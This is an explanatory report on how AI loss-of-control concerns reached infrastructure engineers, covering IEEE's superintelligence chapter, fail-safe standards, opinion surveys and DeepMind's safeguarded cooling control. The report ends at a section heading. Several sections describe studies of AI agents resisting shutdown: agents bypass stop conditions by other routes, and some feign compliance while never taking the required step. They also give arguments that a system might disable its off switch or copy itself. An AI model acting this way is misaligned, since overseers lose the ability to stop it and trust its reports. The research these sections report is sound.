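# How AI alignment concerns reached data center, chip and supercomputing engineers

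## The engineers, their institutions and the concern that reached them

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers and philosophers took it up mainly because they worried that people might lose control of a very capable system whose goal was slightly wrong. The worry is nearly as old as the computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, the mathematician I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control by feedback.

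AI models run on chips, in servers, in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. The people who design and operate all this, called infrastructure engineers here, have their own professional societies, press and conferences. In a data center, the failure they usually have in mind is an outage, because the main measure of success is availability, the share of time the facility is working. A proposal to make AI systems easier to stop therefore reaches people whose careers depend on keeping systems running.

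### Alignment, controllability and loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as an AI system's tendency to apply its abilities in ways that fit what people intend, what they value or the norms they hold. They add that the humans in question vary. A system can do what its developer wants but not what its users want, so anyone who calls a system aligned needs to specify with whom. Developers do most of their alignment work in training, before anyone uses the system.

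Controllability is people's ability to correct, restrict or stop an AI system once it is running. This is close to what an engineer would call control, which the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that good alignment does not make a system controllable, since a system that behaves well on average may still carry on when told to stop. They gave an AI agent (a system that plans and acts through software tools) 900 risky tasks, each with a restriction or stop condition. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, carried on regardless in 63% of them. Publicly available safety add-ons reduced that only to 58% or 59%.

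Those percentages mix failure to stop with susceptibility to jailbreaks, because many of the tasks began as jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The way the agents failed is more telling. They often acknowledged the restriction and then found another route, treating control signals, in the paper's words, as "conversational preferences rather than binding runtime authority". An engineer would recognize that opening a circuit breaker, unlike asking a machine to stop, doesn't depend on the machine's compliance.

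The most useful definition of loss of control for infrastructure comes from Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND. They define it as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which nobody controls the system and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An incident that meets RAND's definition can still be recoverable, so a data center operator can still act, but by the time it meets the stricter definition that chance has probably gone.

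RAND's definition also excludes failures such as a cooling controller misreading a sensor and overheating a server hall, because the controller is neither general-purpose nor, in the relevant sense, autonomous. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) adopt the definition and separate loss of control from misuse and ordinary system failure, on the ground that the latter two have owners whom an authority can order to act. Others use the term more loosely, so people who agree that loss of control is a serious problem may mean different things by it. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), some researchers mean a powerful system's sudden breakout from a laboratory, others a slow slide into dependence on AI, and others the failures of systems already in service.

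An AI system could resist being stopped even without a survival instinct. Once switched off, it can do nothing more towards its objective, so staying on helps with almost any objective, and a capable enough system can work this out. This does little harm if the objective is the right one. But when people notice that a system has the wrong objective, they will want to correct it or shut it down, and either would get in the way of that objective. A capable system with the wrong objective therefore has reason to avoid being stopped, whether by hiding what it is doing, disabling the switch or copying itself elsewhere.

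*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an early formal treatment of whether a robot would let a person switch it off, models a robot that can either act at once, disabling its off switch, or wait for a person who may press the switch. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. A robot certain that U is 1 gets 1 by acting. If it waits, and the person presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, it gets 0.9 on average, so it does better by disabling the switch. Now suppose the robot is unsure, with even odds that U is +10 or −10. Acting is worth 0 on average, but waiting is worth 5 if the person can tell the two cases apart and allows only the good one. In general, the expected value of deferring to a perfectly rational person, E[max(U, 0)], is never below what the robot gets by acting, E[U], or by switching itself off, 0. Uncertainty about the goal therefore gives the robot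 a reason to keep the switch. The result depends heavily on the person's judgment, though. If the person in the second example guessed at random, waiting would be worth 0 on average.

Recent experiments give the argument some support. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 142 scenarios in which a simulated human hands an AI agent a decision about the agent itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or pass its work to a replacement. They counted as self-preservation any behavior that prevented, delayed or reversed the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever reason the agent gave. Across 15 models, self-preservation appeared in 26.4% of episodes, and in 70% of those the human did not get the outcome they needed. Agents resisted most often when deciding whether to give up access or computing resources (69% of episodes), the kind of decision infrastructure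 staff enforce every day. In 43% of self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but the log of its actions showed that it had never taken the required step.

The base scenarios add pressures that encourage resistance, so 26.4% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. Rates ranged from 4% of episodes for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The incentive may be general, but how a developer builds and trains a model evidently strongly affects whether the model acts on it. Whether any of this ends in catastrophe is a separate dispute. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch them.

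### Three communities of engineers

Data center engineers design and run the buildings, including their power supply, backup generators, cooling, networks and server racks. Uptime Institute, an advisory and certification body, rates their facilities in four tiers by how well each keeps running through maintenance and equipment failure. Many of these engineers share hardware designs through the Open Compute Project, which Meta founded. According to Singapore Technology Week's *Open Compute Project (OCP)*, its community includes cloud operators, colocation providers (firms that rent out space in a data center), communications companies and technology suppliers. The project aims for more open, efficient and scalable hardware, according to *OPC Global Summit* (Patrizio, 2026). Its October 2026 summit reportedly drew a record 15,000 people, and the organizers refused entry to anyone who had not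 registered, even those who had already booked travel, according to *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements At OCP* (Martin, 2026). The trade press includes Data Center Dynamics and The Register, a British technology news site with a sardonic style.

Chip engineers design the processors, along with the memory and connections that feed them. They present new designs at Hot Chips, an annual conference in California, and discuss chip design software at the Design Automation Conference (DAC). Their employers lobby through the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the US chip industry.

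Supercomputing engineers build and run very large shared machines, mostly for science, at national laboratories and universities. Their field is called high-performance computing, or HPC, which gives its news site, HPCwire, its name. They meet at ISC in Germany and at SC in the United States. The advertised audience for SC26 was scientists, engineers, policy makers, corporate managers and IT administrators. More than 23,000 people attended the conference in Chicago in November 2026, over 40% more than the year before (Lockwood, *SC'26 recap*, 2026).

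Two professional societies span these fields. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the main society for computing, and IEEE, the world's largest technical professional organization, has over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries. Baxtel's *SC26* lists both as sponsors of the SC conference, through ACM's special interest group on high-performance computing and the IEEE Computer Society. IEEE also publishes IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers of every kind.

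By comparison, the group that brought AI risk to hardware was tiny. 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, a career guide from a nonprofit that steers people toward work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems, urges hardware experts to move into AI governance. It estimated that in mid-2023 about 10 to 20 people motivated by existential risk worked full-time on compute governance, the use of chips and computing power as a tool of AI policy. A chip designer who makes that move has adopted the concern personally, though the profession they left may be unaware of it.

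### The hardware, briefly

An AI model is physically a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs examples through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, which is why security staff worry so much about theft of the weights. Inference needs far less computing power than training, so Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites able to run a dangerous system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

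Engineers call this processing power "compute" and count it in arithmetic operations. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which chip companies first developed for computer graphics. Google's equivalent is the tensor processing unit, or TPU. "Accelerator" here means the chip itself, which is the more common usage, but 80,000 Hours reserves the word for a larger piece of equipment, such as an Nvidia system holding eight H100 chips.

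Firmware is the software stored on a device that starts it up and runs its basic functions, underneath the operating system. Because it loads first, an attacker who alters it can feed false information to everything that loads later. Attestation lets a remote verifier check that a device's firmware is an approved version. The manufacturer places a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. When the device starts, it computes a fingerprint of its firmware. The verifier then sends a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the fingerprint and that number together. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

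A verifier can use attestation to identify a device and the firmware it loaded, but not to determine whether a model running on the chip is aligned. Attestation is still a building block for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or server that report on or limit how someone uses it.

### Adopted, resisted or reframed

Engineers in these communities can respond to an idea from AI safety in three ways that are easy to confuse. One is adoption, in which engineers state the original concern in their own venues or commit money, staff or machine time to it. IEEE did this in December 2016, when the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guidance on autonomous systems, included a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. A talk by a visiting AI safety researcher would be weaker evidence of adoption, since it shows only that the organizers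 were willing to listen.

Resistance here means a stated objection to either the concern or a proposed remedy. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly opposed building kill switches into the company's chips that would let an outside party disable them remotely. He was objecting to a remedy, which does not show what he thinks about loss of control. Silence does not count as resistance, since most engineers have probably never had occasion to object.

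In reframing, engineers redescribe a problem, usually as one they already know how to handle. Lockwood's report from SC26 has a possible case. Researchers had begun running AI coding agents on supercomputers on their own initiative, and the centers were not ready. Someone in AI safety would see unannounced autonomous agents on some of the world's most powerful machines as an oversight problem, but a Harvard team, whose talk Lockwood singles out, treated them as a workload problem. The team sampled processes five times a second on the machines through which users log in, and found that agents invoked file utilities 49 times as often as humans did. Lockwood attributes this to the models having learned from developers' laptops and isolated test environments, with no other users to inconvenience. The case is borderline because nothing suggests that the Harvard team started from a concern about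 loss of control and recast it. They may have found a different problem with the same agents.

How much a source reveals about engineers' beliefs also depends on who wrote it. In August 2026 the security firm IOActive (2026) wrote that the future of AI depends as much on trustworthy infrastructure as on faster accelerators, by which it meant security down to firmware and hardware. IOActive evaluates firmware security for device manufacturers, so its statement is good evidence of what a vendor wants customers to worry about but poor evidence of what engineers believe. Martin's trade-press article on the Open Compute summit consists of product announcements from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and a reader relying on such coverage alone might conclude that attendees cared about nothing else. Lockwood writes as an engineer and acknowledges working for VAST Data, which sells data storage, having only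 a few free hours all week to walk the exhibition floor, and taking notes "biased by what I went looking for".

The institutions also differ in who their members are. Only individuals can join IEEE, and they agree to follow its code of ethics, whereas the members of the Semiconductor Industry Association are companies. The Open Compute Project is somewhere between the two. In *Beyond the rack*, Huang and Hsiao report that Nvidia, AMD and Arm all gained seats on its board. Even an IEEE document doesn't necessarily reflect the views of its half a million engineers. A committee of volunteers wrote the 2016 chapter on superintelligence, for example, although it carried the society's name.

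## Superintelligence in professional bodies and opinion surveys

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) lists six of the volunteers who wrote its chapter on superintelligence. They came mostly from AI safety research, and none had a job designing chips or running data centers. The co-chairs were Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI more capable than people, and Richard Mallah, who directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. The other four were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley; Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell; and Roman Yampolskiy, who ran a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville.

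Alignment concerns entered IEEE's work because its committees were open to newcomers. Its standards arm started a "Global Initiative" on the ethics of autonomous systems early in 2016. The initiative recruited more than a hundred people into committees, and in December it published their eight chapters as a draft for public comment. In his blog post *Ethically Aligned Design*, Winfield (2016), a roboticist who co-chaired the committee on general principles, explains the initiative's appeal. He had seen mostly national efforts in robot ethics, but now the body that had standardized Wi-Fi was taking up the subject, with philosophers, lawyers and diplomats working alongside the engineers. Anyone who cared about the issues could ask to join a committee or propose a new one. His post doesn't mention the superintelligence chapter.

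People in AI safety noticed the IEEE draft at once. In *IEEE released the first draft of their AI ethics guide*, a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum many of them use, one reader was surprised that an IEEE document quoted Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence. Another participant, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had attended the initiative's meeting in The Hague that August. He wrote that several other existential risk researchers had worked on the chapter there and endorsed it, and that he was "confident it would have been terrible" without them. He explained that influence is mostly "showing up". Other readers were less impressed, and one called the document wishy-washy.

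The people who added the concern to the document already held it before they started work there. The chapter is therefore good evidence that IEEE's process was open to the idea, but only weak evidence that IEEE's members shared it.

### What the committee asked for

The committee used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that performs as well as a human or better in many different areas. Superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than that. The committee described four issues and made recommendations for each.

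The first was that unintended behavior becomes more dangerous as a system gets better at pursuing its objective. If designers specify the objective wrongly, a capable system might take control of the channel that delivers its reward, or try something dangerous in order to learn from it. It might also behave badly once conditions differ from those in training. The committee repeated the argument that such a system will by default protect itself and gather resources, unless its objective discourages this. It then asked every AI research team to work toward five goals:

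- research on specific, well-defined safety problems
- systems whose reasoning their operators can understand
- secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe, which the committee called "boxing"
- systems that fail gracefully
- systems that are corrigible, meaning that operators can shut them down and modify them without resistance

Most of this would be familiar to an engineer. Under graceful failure, the committee included hostile inputs and unfamiliar conditions, which any reliability engineer would expect. It also included an unexpected, rapid gain in the system's own capability, which reliability engineers do not usually plan for.

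The second issue was that safety may be hard to add later. The committee gave the example of the programming language C, whose designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the text's length in front of it. This saved memory and looked elegant. But a program that copies such text without checking its length can write past the space set aside for it. Attackers exploit this error, called a buffer overflow, and decades later it was still among the most common and damaging software vulnerabilities. The committee suggested that C's designers might have avoided the problem if they had thought about security as well as memory.

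The committee therefore recommended that AI systems be "safe by design", meaning that the other safety precautions should turn out to be unnecessary if everything goes to plan. A system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators, and is held back only by limits on what it can do, does not meet this standard even if the limits hold. The committee still wanted teams to use boxes, tripwires, monitors and limits on action, but as fail-safes rather than the first line of defense. People who run servers and networks are best placed to supply these precautions, so the committee had in effect made infrastructure the second line of defense. The chapter has no recommendation about chips, power or data centers.

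The third issue was that researchers would face harder ethical and technical questions as systems became more autonomous, yet tended to be optimistic about their own work. The committee wanted organizations to set up boards of impartial experts to review projects from the start, and to decide in advance which events would trigger a special review. Its examples were a system far exceeding expectations, rapidly improving itself, or resisting correction. It also wanted systems designed so that good results would not depend on their operators' virtue.

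The last issue was that future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. The committee therefore asked researchers to share safety work freely, even between competitors, and to be more careful about publishing other results. It also said that staff who thought their laboratory was neglecting safety should be able to tell the wider research community without fear of retribution. The chapter ends with Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

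The same month, an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) presented related views from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell said few researchers had worried about building a system that was too intelligent because intelligent systems are so difficult to build. He wanted the field to aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. The writer who had interviewed him was encouraged that this might apply to unintelligent systems too.

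### How the chapter dropped out

Version 2 appeared in December 2017. IEEE's *Executive Summary* of it gives the new heading as "Safety and Beneficence of Alleged Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)" and adds "according to some theories" to the claim that unintended behavior grows more dangerous. The subject also moved into a group called future technology concerns, alongside autonomous weapons, machines that respond to emotion, and mixed reality.

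The same summary also refers to the "alleged potential for autonomous capacity" of technical systems in general, so somebody involved may have been wary of all such language rather than intending "alleged" as a snub. The new text includes one quite strong claim, that probably not every design for an AGI can be aligned with human interests, so developers should find out how different designs behave as they become more capable.

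According to a disclaimer in the summary, the recommendations were the informed opinions of committee members and did not represent the position or views of IEEE. The initiative planned to have committees vote on each recommendation before the final version, but even those that passed would not be an official IEEE position.

The public comments reveal more about engineers, although they concern the whole document. Version 1 drew over two hundred pages of them. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* collects the comments on version 2. The commenters included many groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia, a retired head of nuclear reactor safety, contributors from Intel and someone at XtremeEDA, a chip design firm, so people in the chip industry had seen the document by early 2018.

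In a comment on the document, Karen Rivoire, whose background was in marketing and human resources, wrote that "fear mongering does not work". She was objecting to pictures of men and of robots taking over, not to the chapter on superintelligence, and she approved of the document's emphasis on well-being.

Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, gave probably the most characteristic response. He argued that autonomous systems are a subset of automated ones, so the existing rules for automation should apply to them, with some adaptation. He cited GAMAB, a railway safety principle under which a new system must be, overall, at least as safe as the one it replaces. Engineers could then build on decades of experience instead of repeating mistakes for which others had "paid dearly with accidents". He pointed out that fail-safe design was already widely used, but he thought it incomplete because some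 systems cause accidents by stopping. An airplane's flight management system, for example, has to keep working in some backup mode, so he wanted the text to cover safe operation as well as safe failure. He also wanted people to have a manual bypass wherever possible.

This is the clearest example of reframing, and much of it is sensible. But GAMAB requires an existing system for comparison, and superintelligence would not replace anything comparable. Vlad himself saw a limit to the approach. People want AI partly to solve problems too complex for humans, and he wrote that in those cases they may not be able to understand the solution either. He called this a "crucial risk/benefit dilemma".

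*Ethically Aligned Design* also reached engineers through IEEE's periodicals. Jonathan How, editor of *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*, made it the subject of his June 2018 editorial. The magazine's readers design feedback controllers, which keep a machine or a cooling plant at its set point.

The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* came out in 2019, at nearly three hundred pages, without the superintelligence chapter. In the acknowledgments, IEEE still thanked Bourgon and Mallah as committee chairs. It said there that three chapters were missing "for timing reasons". The other two covered autonomous weapons and extended reality (previously called mixed reality). IEEE might publish the three chapters later, once they had completed review and been accepted.

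The book also left out extended reality, which makes the official explanation of timing more believable, because that subject is not contentious in the way that weapons and superintelligence are. Still, a society that wanted a broadly acceptable document might have been glad to lose those two. Whatever the reason, a working engineer who picked up the finished book in 2019 would find chapters on law, well-being and personal data, but none on whether people could keep control of a very capable machine.

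### What the fail-safe standard kept

Standards matter more to engineers than guidance documents, which are easy to ignore, because customers can write standards into contracts and regulators can refer to them. The initiative planned from the beginning to produce some. The closest in subject to the superintelligence chapter is P7009, on fail-safe design. IEEE approved the project in June 2017 under its Reliability Society, with Danit Gal as chair.

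According to the project request for IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), systems that keep running after a malfunction can harm users, society and the environment, so developers and operators need clear criteria for ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations in a safe and consistent manner". The standard would explain how to measure how safely a system fails, rate it between weak and strong, and certify the result.

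Graceful failure and the ability of people to stop a system both match what Bourgon's committee had asked for, but the project request omits the committee's reason for thinking that stopping a system might be difficult. The request concerns a system that has malfunctioned, while the system in the superintelligence chapter may be working perfectly in pursuit of the wrong objective and may have reason to avoid being switched off. A fail-safe mechanism built for malfunctions might still work against such a system, but only if its designers assumed that the system could interfere with it.

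Later work from the same group focused even more on ordinary reliability. In *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*, Farrell, Luckcuck, Pullum and colleagues (2021) trace failures to the stresses of the operating environment, a system's inadequate model of that environment, and worn components. Only the inadequate model has much to do with intelligence, and it is a kind of error rather than a conflict between the system's goals and what people want.

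Kenneth Wallace, who became the working group's chair, describes its reading list in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, a short guide to the evidence behind the standard. He says the group drew on a large collection of published literature, which it searched with 40 terms. They include "fail-safe", "anomaly", "recover", "robust" and "ALARP", short for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British rule for deciding how much risk is tolerable. None of the terms refers to alignment, superintelligence or shutdown. Wallace cautions that the terms did not limit what members could read, and that a source's presence in the collection does not prove it influenced the text. Still, the terms give some indication of the problem the group believed it was addressing.

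The process was also slow. The 2017 request projected that the draft would be ready for final approval in October 2019. Balloting began in November 2023, and IEEE (2024) published the standard the following July, seven years after authorizing it. During those years, the language models that made loss of control a public subject were released. In November 2024 IEEE authorized the same working group to start another project, on how to intervene when an autonomous system behaves anomalously.

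A later IEEE project, P3395, resembles the 2016 chapter more closely, though it has no obvious link to it. IEEE authorized the project in September 2023 under the Computer Society's committee on AI standards. The planned *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques* is to address "malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's". Those are the four headings of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety had published three months earlier. IEEE thus gave a standards group the AI safety field's own classification, apparently unchanged. The standard is unfinished, and the project description promises to treat applications only in general terms. If the group follows P7009's pattern, "rogue" could well come to mean malfunctioning by the time a draft is ready for ballot.

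### Extinction risk in the engineers' magazines

Unlike committee documents, which have few readers, IEEE Spectrum goes to the society's whole membership, and it covered superintelligence long before *Ethically Aligned Design*. Its June 2008 issue was a special report on the singularity, the idea that machines able to improve themselves would soon surpass human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the term, wrote about the signs to watch for. Most of the other contributors were doubtful, and the editors' introduction compared believers to people awaiting the Rapture. Among the prominent technologists Spectrum asked for their views was Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who called himself a skeptic, even though believers often cited Moore's law, his prediction that chips would keep getting denser, as a reason to expect the singularity. In 2008 the debate was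 mainly about whether the singularity would happen, and much less about whether anyone could control the result.

ACM gave its members a more practical treatment of the question in October 2015, when its magazine, Communications of the ACM, printed *Rise of Concerns about AI*, by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, each a serving or former president of the main scientific society for AI. They thought computer scientists should keep investigating loss of control, even if they judged the risk small and distant, but gave priority to nearer problems, such as software bugs, cyberattacks and systems that follow instructions too literally. Dietterich and Horvitz kept the original concern but ranked it below these problems, whereas P7009's project request replaced it with a different concern.

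In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Margo Anderson interviewed IEEE members who had signed it for IEEE Spectrum, and reported both their worries and critics' objections. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Yann LeCun, who had shared ACM's Turing Award with them for their work on neural networks, rejected the idea.

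Spectrum responded that June with *The AI Apocalypse: A Scorecard*, which listed where some twenty well-known people stood on whether the success of large language models meant that AGI was likely, and whether AGI would bring disaster if nobody acted. The magazine had treated the subject as a curiosity in its 2008 issue, but now presented it as a dispute among AI experts, in which readers could take sides but chip and power engineers had no particular contribution to make.

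### What the surveys measured

No survey appears to have measured how common the concern is among chip designers or data center engineers as a group. Industry surveys of data center operators cover other topics, such as whether operators would trust AI to run their equipment. The evidence on opinions about catastrophic risk comes from neighboring professions.

IT professionals are the surveyed group closest to data center, chip and supercomputing engineers. In a 2022 survey by Spiceworks, which runs an online community for IT staff, 49% of 1,400 IT professionals agreed that innovations in AI pose an existential threat to humanity. The figure is hard to interpret. Someone could reasonably agree with the statement whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 90%. People also tend to agree with survey statements. And many IT professionals look after office networks and laptops rather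 than data centers full of AI accelerators.

Surveys of AI researchers usefully collect probability estimates, and the largest also compared different wordings of a question about extinction. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and randomly assigned them to different versions of the question. Respondents asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 5%. Those asked for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI gave a median answer of 10%.

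The second event is a special case of the first, so its probability can't be higher. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were randomly assigned and should have given consistent answers. Mentioning loss of control probably made the outcome easier to imagine by bringing a specific story to mind. The median answer to a third version, limited to the next hundred years, was again 5%.

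Wording had a much larger effect on the dates. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions describe nearly the same achievement.

Dietterich, the co-author of the 2015 article, made the related complaint that many of the survey's questions were written from the point of view of people already worried about existential risk. The tests of different wordings partly address this objection. The median stayed between 5% and 10% whichever version people saw, so no single phrase produced the result. But all the versions mentioned extinction, so the tests can't show what researchers would have said if nobody had raised it. They also can't correct for who replied,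 and only about 15% of those invited did. The survey suggests that a large share of AI researchers won't rule out catastrophe when asked, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

AI researchers seem more optimistic when asked a broader question. In a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, published in 2025, just over half thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. This is compatible with the survey by Grace and colleagues, since a person can expect a technology to do more good than harm and still see a 5% chance of disaster. Most respondents to that survey also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

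Severin Field's small 2025 survey, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 participants, including AI engineers, about their views and knowledge. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the self-preservation argument in the 2016 chapter. The participants who worried least were also the least familiar with such ideas.

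That pattern has at least two possible explanations. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may read about them. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two. Either way, if four in five of these specialists had never come across the term, it's unlikely to be better known among people who design cooling systems or power supplies. An engineer who describes loss of control as an ordinary malfunction may well never have heard the argument that a system could resist being stopped, let alone rejected it.

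## Trusting AI to run the data center

Machine-learning software was already running some data center cooling equipment, so operators had to decide how much control to give it and how to take that control back, whether or not they knew the argument about self-preservation. Vigilent, a US software company, has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008, according to Smolaks's analysis for Uptime Institute, *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (2025). The best-documented system is the one DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built for Google's data centers.

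Operators control a large cooling plant's chillers, pumps and cooling towers with setpoints, which are target values such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. Conventional controllers follow hand-written rules, but the best combination of setpoints changes with the weather and the heat load, and there are too many combinations for anyone to write a good rule for each.

### From recommendations to direct control

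In DeepMind's first version, neural networks recommended settings, which operators vetted and carried out. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reported the result. The trade publication ACHR News (2016) reported that Google tested the system on a live data center by turning the recommendations on and off. The system also used further predictions to simulate each recommendation and check that it would keep the building within its operating limits.

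The operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment, but they found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators themselves asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. This account is plausible, though DeepMind had an interest in telling the story this way. Human approval of every action is an obvious safeguard for any AI system, and here the operators who gave that approval wanted to drop it after about two years.

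### How the control loop works

From 2018 the system controlled cooling directly at several Google data centers. Every five minutes it sent a snapshot from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software then selected the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfied a set of safety constraints. It sent these instructions back to the data center, where a local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

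*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar algorithm in much more detail. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems, to test it at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The controller read 50 measurements and adjusted 12 settings. At each step it considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met 59 constraints on the settings themselves. Another 24 constraints applied to the effects of an action, such as a temperature staying below a limit, so the controller had to predict whether the action would break them.

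The controller measured uncertainty by how much predictions differed between several neural networks that had started from different random values. It rejected an action if μ + ασ > u, where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread between networks, u is the limit and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose that water must stay below 20°C and α is 1. An action with a predicted temperature of 19°C and a spread of 0.5°C passes, because the total is 19.5°C. Another with a prediction of 18.5°C and a spread of 2°C fails, because the total is 20.5°C, even though its predicted temperature is lower. Among the actions that passed, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after a similar allowance for uncertainty. Sometimes it tried a less certain one to gather data.

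Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for the Google system. The software used uncertainty estimates to discard low-confidence actions. Each remaining action had to satisfy both a list of constraints that operators had defined and the local system's separate list. The cloud software and the building stayed in constant communication, and continuous monitoring checked for constraint violations. If the AI violated a constraint, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer. Conventional rules could run the cooling without AI, and operators could override the AI or turn off AI control at any time. DeepMind also limited the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which reduced the savings.

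The limits were hard to write. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether something was wrong, but could not list every constraint in advance because they had never needed to. Some of the constraints they did list conflicted, which left the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade the AI to do things that the old rule-based controller already did, so the team relaxed them. The 2016 IEEE chapter had raised this problem of specifying an objective correctly in its discussion of superintelligence, and here it arose on a machine with 12 settings. Fortunately, the mistakes that Luo and colleagues describe mostly made the controller too cautious.

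The team also found that a model could predict energy use accurately and still be useless for choosing settings. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so early networks learned to rely on the weather and load and ignore the settings. They caught this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

### The savings, and what operators run now

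By Google's own figures from 2018, direct control used about 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline when it started, and about 30% less after nine months. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2018 objection that the 40% claim from 2016 lacked peer review and reproducibility. Later results are mostly smaller. Luo and colleagues saved 9% and 13% at their two sites, against conventional controllers that had been improved for the trial, and the 2026 paper cites savings of 14–21% in a production data center. The baselines differ, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns operators that such figures may be of little use for judging their own buildings.

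Operators can now buy this kind of control. Smolaks names Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics as suppliers of software that adjusts cooling setpoints automatically. Vigilent says its product has never caused an outage, and credits safeguards that turn the cooling fully on if the AI has a problem. Other systems only make recommendations. Equinix, which rents out data center space, describes one such model in *The Sustainability Stack* (2026), which uses live sensor data. The company expects communication between AI agents to save technicians more time. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Data Center Survey 2026* that language models are also coming into use, mainly as additions to building management software.

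The more ambitious learning methods still rarely control data centers directly. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from the results of its actions, as being at an early stage in production-scale data centers. Researchers have responded by adding safeguards. One approach described in a review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), first trains a controller to imitate existing practice and then corrects its unsafe actions before they take effect. This produced far fewer temperature violations than simply penalizing violations during training. Supercomputing centers have similar reservations, and *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) rejects an opaque optimizer for the largest machines because operators would be reluctant to trust it.

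### What operators told Uptime Institute

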